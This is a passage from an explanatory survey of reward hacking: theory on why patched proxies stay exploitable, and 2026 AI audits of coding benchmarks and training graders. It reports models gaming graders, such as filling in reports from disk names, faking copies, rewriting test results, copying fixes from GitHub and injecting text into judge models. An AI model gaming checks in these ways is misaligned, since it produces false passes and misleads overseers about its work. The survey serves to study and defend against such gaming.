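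The argument assumes that human values are complex. The boundary of what counts as "low-value" is enormously complicated, and a set of examples labelled by people is unlikely to cover every dimension of it. *Nearest unblocked strategy* therefore predicts that the problem will return each time someone adds a patch and the optimiser then gains a wider range of policies. A comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives a real example, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which devised strategies for a naval wargame. Several times, when rule changes blocked its strategies, it found nearby ones.

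The post leaves open whether a system could learn from enough example patches to infer the rest, including quite different restrictions such as "Don't imprison small children". It also raises the concern that the system might learn to manipulate people instead. Language models' knowledge of what people want makes such inference more plausible than it was for older systems, but a model has to apply that knowledge to behaviour that an optimiser selected for passing the model's checks.

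The patch argument is weaker when honest work can earn the maximum score. If the repaired proxy gave C the same score as A, 0.6, then by the formula C would still be about one nine-hundredth as likely as A at any λ. The optimiser gains by cheating only where it can't earn the maximum score honestly, or where cheating was already more likely than honest work, as in the digit-replacement task with its misleading hints.

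### What the theorems prove

Yudkowsky's arguments are informal. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, prove a theorem that bears directly on the error premise. Write J(π) for the expected reward of a policy π. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_true(π) > J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′).

In words, switching from π to π′ would raise the proxy and lower the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are unhackable. The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and actions, and that the set of available policies contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. Under these conditions, any two unhackable rewards are equivalent, meaning they rank all policies in the same order,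 unless one of them is trivial and gives every policy the same value.

A repaired proxy is therefore unhackable in this sense only if it ranks all policies as the true goal does, or ranks them all equally. Summaries often omit the first condition. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* states that a proxy is unhackable if and only if either the proxy or the true reward is constant, which would make even a doubled copy of the true reward hackable, although it ranks all policies the same way.

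The theorem has a geometric explanation. Each state and action contributes its reward multiplied by how often the policy visits it, with later visits counting for less, and the policy's expected reward is the sum of these contributions. Expected reward is therefore a linear function of the visit counts. If two linear functions don't increase in exactly the same direction, there is always some direction in which one rises and the other falls. The optimiser can move in that direction if the available policies include every small adjustment.

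Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. The proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must either clean a room or leave it, no change that raises the proxy lowers the true total. This no longer holds if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true total, while a 90% chance of cleaning only the attic, and otherwise nothing, has an expected score of 0.9 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy by 0.9 and lowers the true total by 0.1.

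That loss is small, and the theorem would apply equally to a loss of one millionth. It proves that a wrongly ranked pair exists, but not that an optimiser will reach it or that it would matter if one did. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, since it also covers cases where some excellent behaviour has a low proxy score. A robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find a way to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that the proxy would not reward it for doing so. Skalse and colleagues cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. Skalse and colleagues also remarked in 2022 that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice, which looks less accurate given what METR reported about frontier models in 2025.

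Ignoring poor policies does not make the proxy unhackable, because the set of all nearly optimal policies also contains an open set. For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that any true reward has some proxy that is non-trivial, not equivalent to it, and unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding a condition (the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line) and gives a new proof of the main theorem. An auditor can make little direct use of the finite result, because constructing the safe proxy requires knowing the true reward. But the result does support repairs that remove behaviours instead of rescoring them, such as moving a grader into a separate workspace, as Zeng and colleagues do.

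To guarantee that a rescored proxy selects a good output, we would need a limit on its error across all possible outputs. If its scores were always within η of true quality, the output it scored highest would be at most 2η worse than the best one. Audits of ordinary outputs can't establish such a limit, because they rarely include outputs like C.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also extends the impossibility result to simulations. This affects an auditor that tests a repair by simulating what an optimiser would do. A simulation is exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from reality. On any policy set that contains an open set, every imperfect simulation is exploitable unless it preserves the true ranking or one of the two rankings is trivial. Here even a finite set brings no general guarantee. The outlook improves if the auditor tolerates reversals in which the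 two policies differ by no more than ε in either reality or the simulation. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, no larger reversal can occur as long as the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that count, is at most

H = ½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)],

where δ is the largest error in the simulation's next-state probabilities, measured as total variation distance. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, H is 11 steps. Reducing δ a hundredfold raises it only to 101. Simulated tests are thus more trustworthy for short tasks than for long ones.

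*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reports a proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimising an evaluation with finitely many dimensions must under-invest in the qualities the evaluation omits. Skalse and colleagues describe an earlier result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in which optimising a proxy that omits relevant features can push true reward arbitrarily low. That result assumes diminishing returns and rising opportunity costs, so effort spent on measured features comes increasingly at the expense of the others. An auditor who adds one missing quality to the proxy protects that quality but not those the proxy still omits.

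### Limiting the optimisation

One could accept that the repaired proxy contains errors but reply that optimisation need not be strong enough to exploit them. In the three-output example, A's share under the repaired proxy peaks at 97.8% when λ is about 0.087, and stronger optimisation lowers it. Under the old proxy, any amount of optimisation makes the model worse.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that when a single setting controls the strength of optimisation, and the resulting distributions meet broad conditions, true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation gets stronger. A developer who sees true reward peak and begin to fall can therefore stop there, because no higher peak will follow.

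To find where true quality peaks, the developer has to measure it, and an auditor lacks such a measure. But a small, expensive sample of human judgements may be enough to decide when to stop training, because choosing among a dozen saved versions of a model puts far less optimization pressure on those judgements than training on them would.

Another option is a quantilizer, which Skalse and colleagues list among the alternatives to maximising a reward. It samples at random from the best-scoring fraction of the starting distribution. If that fraction is one tenth, no output can become more than ten times as likely as it was at the start. In the example, the repaired proxy would give 99% A and 1% C, however high C's score. But this protects only against rare failures, and B is common enough to fill the entire top tenth under the old proxy.

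Gans recommends a larger λ as the cautious choice when developers have to build preferences into training. This reduces performance, because the limit stops rare excellent answers, as well as rare exploits, from becoming common.

### Auditing again during training

The delay premise fails when audits are repeated. Before training, a sample of 100 outputs has about a 10% chance of containing C. After training on the repaired proxy at λ = 0.05, that chance is over 99%, while A still accounts for 94% of outputs. Optimisation therefore makes the flaw easy to find before the flaw does much harm. If the auditor then cuts C's score to 0.3, training can continue to λ = 0.02 with more than 99.9% of outputs good.

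This works only if the auditor recognises C as bad. If C scored well because it exploits a gap in the auditor's judgement, the same auditor will approve it again. The failure must also grow slowly enough to catch, but Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which the true reward collapsed suddenly.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that a proxy repaired by their method is unhackable relative to only two policies, the repaired proxy's own optimum and a reference policy. If the optimum scores higher than the reference policy on the repaired proxy, it is no worse by the true reward. This guarantee is far weaker than ranking all policies correctly, and it does not cover the intermediate policies that training passes through. Still, this comparison is all a developer needs to know whether a round of repair and training has left the model worse off.

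Repeated correction is more practical when each correction takes little work. When objectives may change, Gans advises keeping a broadly capable model and using a separate scorer to choose among its outputs. The developer can then replace a faulty scorer without retraining the model. If the proxy was built into the model's training, the developer also has to undo its effects on the model.

### Keeping more than one objective

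The premise that an optimiser treats its proxy as a fixed target is also open to question, because it can instead treat a repaired proxy as evidence about the goal. Inverse reward design does this, and so do assistance games, in which the AI's payoff depends on a person's true reward, which the AI has to infer. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) points out that such an agent has no incentive to deceive the person, since a misleadingly high score earns it nothing.

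A simple version uses several auditors. Suppose a second auditor gives A and B the same scores as the first but gives C only 0.1, and the optimiser uses the lower score for each output. C's score then drops from 0.8 to 0.1, and at λ = 0.02 nearly every output is A. If both auditors give C 0.8, taking the lower score changes nothing. A second auditor therefore helps only if its blind spots differ from the first's, which is doubtful for two copies of one model or two models trained on similar text.

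*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* describes a related method by Ramé and colleagues, who average the parameters of several reward models to smooth out their individual errors and report less reward hacking on held-out tests. The paper also shows that its own robust training objective is equivalent to an ordinary objective with an added regularisation term, so in that case accounting for uncertainty about the goal has much the same effect as limiting the optimisation.

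### Errors that are harmless or helpful

The harm premise is that an error in the new proxy is harmful. But many exploits on record have been fairly innocuous. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the usual result as benign but unintended behaviour. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove that some errors have almost no effect on training, while others speed up progress towards the true goal. They study policy gradient, the usual family of methods for training language models by reinforcement learning, in a simplified setting with one prompt, a linear model and exact gradients.

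Scoring errors on low-scoring outputs are generally harmless, unless the best output wrongly receives a low score. Training makes outputs that score below the model's current average less likely, so it seldom matters whether a bad answer receives 0.1 or 0.3.

Errors about rare outputs are also harmless, for a time. Shang and colleagues compare training on the true reward with training on a proxy that is wrong only about a set of outputs Z. They prove that the two policies differ by at most ε up to time T if the starting probability of Z is no more than

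2ε / (Δ · exp(10B²T)),

where Δ is the largest error in the proxy and B reflects the scale of the model's features. The permitted probability shrinks exponentially as training goes on. This fits the example of C, which had a starting probability of 0.001 and mattered little under light optimisation but dominated under heavy optimisation. The result therefore narrows the regress objection without refuting it.

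The proxy errors that help training involve mediocre outputs. If a mediocre output starts out much more likely than the best one, training may first make the mediocre output even more likely and then stall there for an arbitrarily long time. In one simulation, the best output earned 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the rest −1, and the policy got stuck on the mediocre output. When the experimenters wrongly scored the mediocre output −1, the policy moved straight to the best one. Correcting that score would make the proxy more accurate but slow down training.

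Shang and colleagues found a similar effect in a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which had to satisfy two constraints in each response. One grader gave half marks for each constraint, and the other gave marks only for satisfying both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, half marks could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing grader could lead it to learn both. In other cases with a similar imbalance, the model learned both constraints with half marks and failed with the all-or-nothing grader. An auditor can't classify an error by reading the grader alone, because the error's effect also depends on the model being trained.

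Predicting the effect is difficult even with access to the model. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and adjusted the standard accuracy measure so that it no longer penalised errors likely to be harmless. The adjusted measure was usually better at predicting which reward model would produce the most improvement, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

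## What AI audits of published benchmarks and training environments have found

During 2026, several teams used AI to audit graders that developers were already using to compare or train models. Some auditors tried to earn credit without doing the task, which exposes false passes. Others looked for contradictions among a task's instructions, reference solution and tests. This method more often exposes correct solutions that the grader rejects and tasks that nobody could complete as written.

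### Insecure measurement and wrong checks

Wang and colleagues reviewed reported cases of reward hacking and sorted their causes into the eight classes that BenchJack searches for. In six of them, the model under test can interfere with the grading or see the answers. In the other two, weak string matching and evaluation logic gaps, the grader checks the wrong thing even without interference.

| Problem | Flaw class | What goes wrong | Example |
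|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure measurement | Isolation failure | The model and the grader share a workspace or process | SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of 500 programming tasks, runs its tests alongside files the model created |
| Insecure measurement | Answers shipped with the test | The model can reach the reference answers | NetArena (network management) published 5,000 questions with their answers |
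| Insecure measurement | Remote code execution | The grader runs part of the model's answer as code | AgentBench (mixed tasks), in its database section |
| Insecure measurement | Prompt injection | Text in the answer can instruct a judging model | WebArena (web navigation) does not separate the answer from the judge's instructions |
| Insecure measurement | Trusting untrusted output | The grader relies on evidence the model could have written | FrontierSWE (programming) reads the score from a file the model can write to |
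| Insecure measurement | Excessive permissions | The model has powers the task does not need | AgentBench runs one component with full administrator rights |
| Wrong check | Weak string matching | The grader looks for expected words instead of a correct answer | WebArena accepts some answers that merely contain the right word |
| Wrong check | Evaluation logic gap | The scoring rule does not test what the task asks | MLE-bench (machine-learning engineering) does not treat a crash during scoring as a failure |

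Insecure measurement is generally easier to search for than wrong checks. An auditor can trace which data the model controls without knowing much about the task, and simple code checkers can find every place where a grader executes text as code. BenchJack uses such checkers, but Wang and colleagues note that they miss many errors of logic. An auditor has to understand what the task is for to notice a wrong check.

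Zeng and colleagues describe a task that asked for a script to assess the health of disks from their diagnostic data. The grader checked the script's reports on sample disks with names such as "healthy_ssd" and "failing_hdd". One model's script ignored the diagnostic data and filled in each report from the disk's name. Moving the grader to a separate, protected workspace would not have helped, because the script never touched the grader. The flaw could also be called a leaked answer, since the names gave away the diagnosis, which suggests changing the test data instead. Neutral names would defeat this script, whereas testing on unfamiliar disks would also defeat one that had memorised the expected reports.

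Another task was to write a script that clones a disk image. The grader checked that the clone existed and matched the original byte for byte. The model's script gave the original file a second name instead of making an independent copy.

### Attacking graders

BenchJack first maps how a benchmark computes its scores, then scans it for the eight classes of flaw. It records the location and severity of each suspected flaw and the tasks it affects. To demonstrate the flaws, it then builds an exploit that scores as high as possible.

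Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack with Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, on ten benchmarks containing between 17 and 5,030 tasks each. It produced a working exploit for all ten and near-perfect scores on nine, without solving any tasks. AgentBench was the exception because its tasks differ so much from one another. The exploit succeeded on every task in AgentBench's database section, but on fewer than 90% of tasks overall.

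The ledger lists 219 distinct flaws. This total is a weak indicator of how easy the benchmarks are to cheat, because most of the flaws affect either one task or every task in a benchmark. Isolation failures are a fairly small share of the flaws, but a single one can make a whole benchmark exploitable. They contributed to the exploits for four of the ten benchmarks, as did trusting output that the model could have written.

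BenchJack had access to each grader's source code. Zeng and colleagues withheld the graders' source code in a separate probe of 1,860 tasks from five sets of command-line problems. They gave each task to three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) and told them to find shortcuts past the grader. The models passed the grader 4,848 times. A judging model classified 75% of these passes as hacks and the rest as honest solutions.

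At least one hack succeeded on 409 tasks (22%). Of these, 238 came from SETA, a collection of automatically generated tasks for training agents. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, which developers widely use to compare leading models, hacks succeeded on 47 of 89 tasks (53%).

### Comparing the parts of a task

Attacks of this kind can't reveal when a grader rejects good work. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, which looks for contradictions between a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and software environment. A language model works out what the task requires and checks the other parts against it. It merges duplicate findings, rates the severity of each and its confidence in it, and drops those with a confidence below 0.3. BenchGuard doesn't have to run the task, but it can also read programs that agents wrote in earlier attempts.

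Tu and colleagues used ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that nine subject-matter experts had helped to validate, as one of their two main test cases. The audit found 12 defects that the benchmark's authors confirmed. In one task, the instructions named a different data file from the one the reference solution used. In another, the instructions specified molecules in SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures, but the grading script checked for drug names, so a model that followed the instructions would fail. Tu and colleagues suggest that benchmark authors overlook such mismatches because they are too familiar with their own solutions.

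Their other test case is a more independent measure of what BenchGuard misses. Experts had already reviewed 50 bioinformatics tasks from BIXBench and revised 17 of them, correcting what Tu and colleagues count as 24 issues. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, identified 13 of these exactly (54%), and five models together found 20 (83%). The five-model audit cost less than $15 but produced 383 findings, including duplicates. Keeping only the issues that at least three models had identified exactly would have left 11 of the 24.

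Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), a team led by a different Wang, took this approach on a far larger scale in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. They used a system called Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA) to examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. They took the benchmarks from the releases of five recent models and from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, and excluded those with inherently subjective grading. Claude Opus 4.7 read each task's instructions, tests and grading setup, but no attempts at the task.

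An issue counted as major if it made the task unsolvable, for example because two instructions conflicted, and as minor if someone with enough expertise could work around it. At least one major issue appeared in 25.7% of tasks, and another 15.1% had only minor ones.

The audit found major issues in 13.2% of mathematics tasks, 14.1% of coding tasks, 41.5% of medical tasks, and 42.2% of safety and alignment tasks. In mathematics, unclear instructions caused most of the problems. In safety benchmarks, about half of the problems were in the evaluation itself, which often relies on judge models and written scoring guides. So major issues were most common where a correct answer is hard to define, even though the audit excluded the most subjective benchmarks.

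Models' average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 when the tasks flagged by ABA were removed. This could be because the flagged tasks reject good work, but it could also be because ABA tends to flag tasks that are merely hard.

### Checking exploits against a known fix

In the attacks and comparisons described so far, a judge often decides whether a finding is real. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) settles more of these questions by running code. Each task in the audit is to fix a reported software problem, and comes with tests and a reference fix. A task counts as hackable if a patch (a proposed code change) passes its tests but behaves differently from the reference fix.

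The attacking model sees the problem report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, which it must not reproduce. It proposes up to three patches. If a patch passes the tests, Rajan first compares the patch's text with that of the reference fix, then runs both on 6 to 12 inputs written by another model.

The original version of the audit, from June 2026, reported that 14 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified (28.6%) were hackable. The revised paper lowers the rate to 22.4%, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, because on three of those tasks the only patch that passed was the reference fix. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the rate on the same tasks and tests rises to 57.8%, averaged over three runs, so a hackability rate depends on the attacker as well as the grader.

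When the attacker could not see any of the reference fix, the rate fell to 32.0%, and 31% of the attacker's passing "exploits" matched the reference fix. Rajan attributes this to small fixes, for which the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the correct one. The models may also have memorised some fixes from this well-known benchmark.

A patch can behave differently from the reference fix and still be correct. The rates fall to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5 if we count only differences on cases that the problem report describes. The sample is narrow, since the 49 tasks come from only two of the benchmark's 12 software projects. In R2E-Gym, a collection built for training, between 2 and 4 of 16 usable tasks were hackable.

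Newer benchmarks vary widely in how vulnerable they are to attack. One-shot attacks by Sonnet 5.5 beat 23 of 100 sampled tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, even though its maintainers had spent 404 engineer-hours repairing it. The model's attacks beat only 9 of 112 tasks in DeepSWE, another programming benchmark, and 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1.

### How many findings hold up

The audits differ in how they confirmed their findings and in what they took as a finding:

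| Audit | What was checked, and how | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BenchJack | Exploits for ten benchmarks, by running the official evaluation | All ten worked |
| Probe of terminal tasks | 49 tasks with at least one judged hack, by hand | No false alarms |
| BenchGuard on ScienceAgentBench | 12 reported defects, by the benchmark's authors | All 12 confirmed |
| ABA, major issues | 56 findings from 12 benchmarks, by hand | 73% correct, 91% at least partly correct |
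| ABA, minor issues | 30 findings from the same benchmarks, by hand | 63% correct, 83% at least partly correct |
| ABA with recordings of attempts | 25 major findings on SWE-bench Verified, by hand | 92% correct, 96% at least partly correct |
| Code environments, June version | 14 tasks reported as hackable, by comparison with the reference fix | 11 of 14 upheld |

Running an exploit is the most certain way to confirm a flaw, but it confirms only the flaws that the exploit uses, not the rest of the 219 that BenchJack listed. In the terminal-task probe, finding no errors in 49 tasks is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6% if those tasks were typical. They may not have been, because they were the first 49 with a judged hack rather than a random sample.

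ABA's findings are less certain because its auditor relies mostly on reading. If 73% of the findings were correct across the whole audit, the share of tasks with a major issue would be about 19% instead of 25.7%, or about 23% if partly correct findings count. This adjustment is rough because the reviewers checked findings, not tasks, and they sampled only 56, so the true rate of correct findings could be anywhere from about 60% to 83%. Recordings of agents' attempts seem to help the auditor, though all 25 findings in that row come from one benchmark.

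ABA's auditor also did fairly well at finding problems that people had identified independently. It found 14 of 21 issues that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 chose to repair, and it flagged both tasks that OpenAI singled out when explaining why it stopped using SWE-bench Verified.

The 12 confirmed defects are not enough to calculate BenchGuard's precision, because its models also reported many other findings. On the revised BIXBench tasks, 23% to 47% of findings exactly matched an expert's revision, depending on the model. Tu and colleagues warn that this share isn't precision either, because experts also miss defects. For example, all five models reported that one reference solution drops two samples that the instructions never mention, but the experts had not recorded this.

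Still, most of the unmatched findings were not hidden defects. Tu and colleagues sorted 272 of them in less than an hour and considered only 24 to be strong possible errors. Those 24 described five separate problems. The other findings included scoring warnings, debatable scientific choices and minor requests for clarification. BenchGuard users can therefore expect to find useful leads, but also to sift through many less useful findings.

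Model judges can also be much less reliable than the terminal-task probe suggests. In a small repair trial, Rajan asked one model to write new tests to block known exploits and a judging model to predict whether each test would work. Of the tests the judge approved, 61 gave a conclusive result when run, and only 31 of those worked. Recognising a completed hack from a full record is probably easier than predicting how a test will behave.

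### What the counts leave out

Three of these audits covered SWE-bench Verified and came to very different conclusions. BenchJack could beat nearly every task, Rajan's attackers could beat between 22% and 58%, and ABA found major issues in about 14% of coding tasks overall. All three can be right because they checked different things. BenchJack shows that a model could rewrite the test results, Rajan examines whether the tests can tell a wrong fix from the reference, and ABA mainly checks whether the task is solvable and fairly graded.

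Categories can overlap even within one audit. The BenchJack paper's summary table lists the main SWE-bench flaw under trusting untrusted output, while its appendix uses it as an example of isolation failure. Both descriptions are accurate, so comparisons between classes mean less than the total suggests. Totals can also change: Rajan cites an earlier paper by several of Zeng's co-authors that reports 323 hackable tasks out of 1,968, apparently from much the same collection as the 409 out of 1,860.

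Standards of proof can matter even more. Rajan checked 1,344 passing patches that five leading models had submitted for DeepSWE and found 12 (0.9%) to be wrong. TestJack, another 2026 audit, rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE attempts. The two audits covered different models and attempts, but Rajan also counted a patch as wrong only if it showed a difference in behaviour on a stated requirement and three model reviews agreed. Rajan's figure is therefore a lower bound.

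The counts exclude flaws that the auditor missed, and there are signs that these are common. Without recordings of attempts, ABA caught on average only 53% of the major issues that it found in the same benchmarks with recordings. The 12 wrong DeepSWE patches came from eight tasks. The check left out tasks that had already been fixed, so Rajan's earlier attack had apparently failed to beat any of the eight.

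Different audit methods also miss different flaws. On Terminal-Bench-Science, whose graders score scientific results, an agent given an hour to attack each task beat none of the 61 tasks it finished. Rajan then tried the simpler method of damaging the reference answers in known ways and submitting them. Five of the 40 graders tested this way accepted clearly wrong answers, including one that gave full credit when the key results were missing.

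A demonstrated exploit proves that a flaw exists, but not that a model would find it in ordinary training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't show frontier models using BenchJack's exploits in normal runs, and that some of the exploits might be hard for a model to devise. The attackers in the terminal-task probe were in a more realistic position because they lacked the source code, but they had been told to cheat. A model in training isn't told to cheat, although it makes far more attempts.

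Across 134 public submissions to SWE-bench, tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack had pass rates 28.6 percentage points higher than other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of this gap disappears when the hackable tasks are compared only with other tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could pass at all, so weak tests do not appear to be its main cause. Rajan finds only a modest additional effect of hackability.

Better evidence comes from data that developers have already used for training. The 5,016 agent attempts released with SWE-smith were kept because they passed their tests, and were used to train a coding model. Rajan ran 873 of these attempts whose patches differed from the reference fix, and 19.4% behaved differently from it on a case described in the problem report. A reviewing model judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes, and a second reviewer's verdicts give a range of 6.4% to 10.5%. No person labelled these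 cases. The corresponding rate was 5.4% in R2E-Gym's training data and 2.3% in a sample of 384 rewarded attempts from an NVIDIA release.

Some of the wrong fixes were tailored to the tests, including one that checked for the exact path a test would use. Others look like incomplete or careless work. Of the nine wrong fixes in NVIDIA's data, seven were partial or broke something else, and the other two passed because the tests covered only unrelated changes. An auditor who searches only for tampering would miss many of the false passes that models produce without being told to cheat. Rajan makes no claim about how training on such data affects a model, and cites a preregistered experiment by Zhang in which leaky tests made a difference of only 0.20 points on held-out problems.

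## What OpenAI and Anthropic found when they audited measures they rely on

Companies that train AI models can audit graders with evidence that outside researchers rarely have, such as records of training runs. They also have more at stake, because OpenAI uses benchmark results to help decide whether a model is safe to release, and Anthropic uses training environments to shape how its Claude models behave. In 2026 both companies reported faults they had found in these measures.

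### OpenAI drops SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was already a repaired version of SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark that takes its hidden tests from the open-source projects behind its tasks. Some of these tests rejected correct fixes, and many problem descriptions were vague, so in 2024 OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 for SWE-bench Verified.

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes its audit of the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults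 in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for functionality missing from the task description. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

In one task, the tests load a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the task description. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another, the original fix dealt with three problems, but the task describes only one of them. Models often solved that one but failed the tests for the other two.

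The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that its model found difficult. The roughly 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, but the true share could be higher because the audit left out the other 362. Auditing tasks that models fail is an efficient way to find false rejections, but it would rarely catch tasks with weak tests, which tend to look easy. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (2026) avoids this bias in an audit of 2,265 training tasks from the SWE-Gym collection. Its AI auditors never see how often models pass a task, and an error counts only if they can reproduce it by running code.

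OpenAI's second concern was memorisation. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One task's tests required a parameter that its description did not explicitly specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, a judging model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

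Memorisation makes false rejections harder to notice. If a test requires a name that the task doesn't state, it rejects most correct solutions but accepts one from a model that remembers the original fix. The score then partly measures how much of the benchmark a model saw in training. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of longer tasks developed by Scale AI. To support this recommendation, it reported that the same questioning had turned up fewer and milder cases of memorisation on SWE-bench Pro, but this gave no reason to expect the tests to be fairer.

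### OpenAI withdraws its recommendation

Less than five months later, OpenAI had also audited SWE-bench Pro. Leading models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI did much of the reviewing. An automated filter first read each task's instructions, its tests and models' attempts at it, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had those tasks reviewed in two ways.

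For the first review, investigator agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, examined each task. They could run the tests and look for common failures in models' attempts. They could also read the project's code, which helped them tell a real omission from a detail that a competent programmer could infer from it. After the agents made several independent passes, a researcher read their summaries and made the final judgement.

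For the second review, five experienced software engineers examined each task. They judged it from the instructions, tests and reference solution before reading the filter's analysis, and referred disagreements for further investigation.

| | Agents, with a researcher's final judgement | Five engineers per task |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Share of all 731 tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
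| Share of the 286 flagged tasks | 70% | 87% |
| Share of all tasks with low-coverage tests as the main fault | 4.1% | 9.4% |

The engineers' judgements overlapped with the agent review's fault categories in 74% of cases. They differed partly because the engineers more often gave a task several labels. The largest gap was in low-coverage tests, which check too little of the requested feature and so let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose this as the most common problem in about 69 tasks, compared with about 30 in the agent review.

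This gap matters for training because low-coverage tests produce false passes, which reinforce bad work. Such tests may also be harder for an agent to spot than overly strict ones. A record of a failed attempt can show that a test is too strict, but a reviewer usually has to think of a wrong solution that would pass a test to see that it is too weak.

Adding tests can create the opposite error. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes SWE-ABS, a project that strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Its developers had to revise or remove their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests were tied to particular behaviour of the reference fix.

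Other faults in SWE-bench Pro were simple contradictions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified a single space while its hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark without naming a replacement. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the announcement to 8 July, the week OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol.

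### What the first filter could miss

OpenAI's two totals cover only the tasks that its automated filter flagged. The agents and engineers did not review the other 445, so their results don't show how many broken tasks the filter missed. If 10% of the unflagged tasks were also broken, the engineers' total would rise from 249 to about 294, or 40% of the benchmark. OpenAI could have estimated the number missed by asking the engineers to review a random sample of unflagged tasks. If they had found no faults in a sample of 100, OpenAI could have been 95% confident that no more than about 3% of the unflagged tasks, or about 13, were broken.

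The agreement between agents and engineers has the same limitation. Both groups worked on tasks that already looked suspicious, and the engineers could consult the filter's analysis after forming their first impression. A fault in a task the filter didn't flag counts as neither agreement nor disagreement.

A later review, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), covered the whole benchmark. It repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, changing or removing 66% in total. That percentage is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because in 223 of the repaired tasks the only specific change was to files used in grading, such as scripts that ran more tests than necessary.

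Their work also shows that AI audits can miss many faults. After two earlier rounds of repair, they ran two audits with AI agents, which together flagged 200 tasks. They then reviewed the whole set a final time and added missing requirements to the instructions of 94 more tasks, most of which neither audit had flagged. The tests for these tasks enforced requirements that the instructions never stated, which is the same kind of fault that OpenAI had been looking for.

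The two AI audits also found different problems. One compared the instructions with the tests and reference solution without running anything. The other examined failed attempts by four combinations of model and software, and 39 of the 54 tasks it flagged had been missed by the first audit. Human engineers rejected the agents' flags on 45 of the 200 tasks as false alarms, most often because the agents had wrongly claimed that the instructions gave away the solution.

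Another problem with SWE-bench Pro falls outside OpenAI's four fault categories. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis removed the benchmark from its coding index in mid-June because some models copied the correct solution from a project's history. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied fixes from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model passed only 237 of those tasks. A reviewer who compares a task's instructions with its tests would not notice the copying, because both can be sound.

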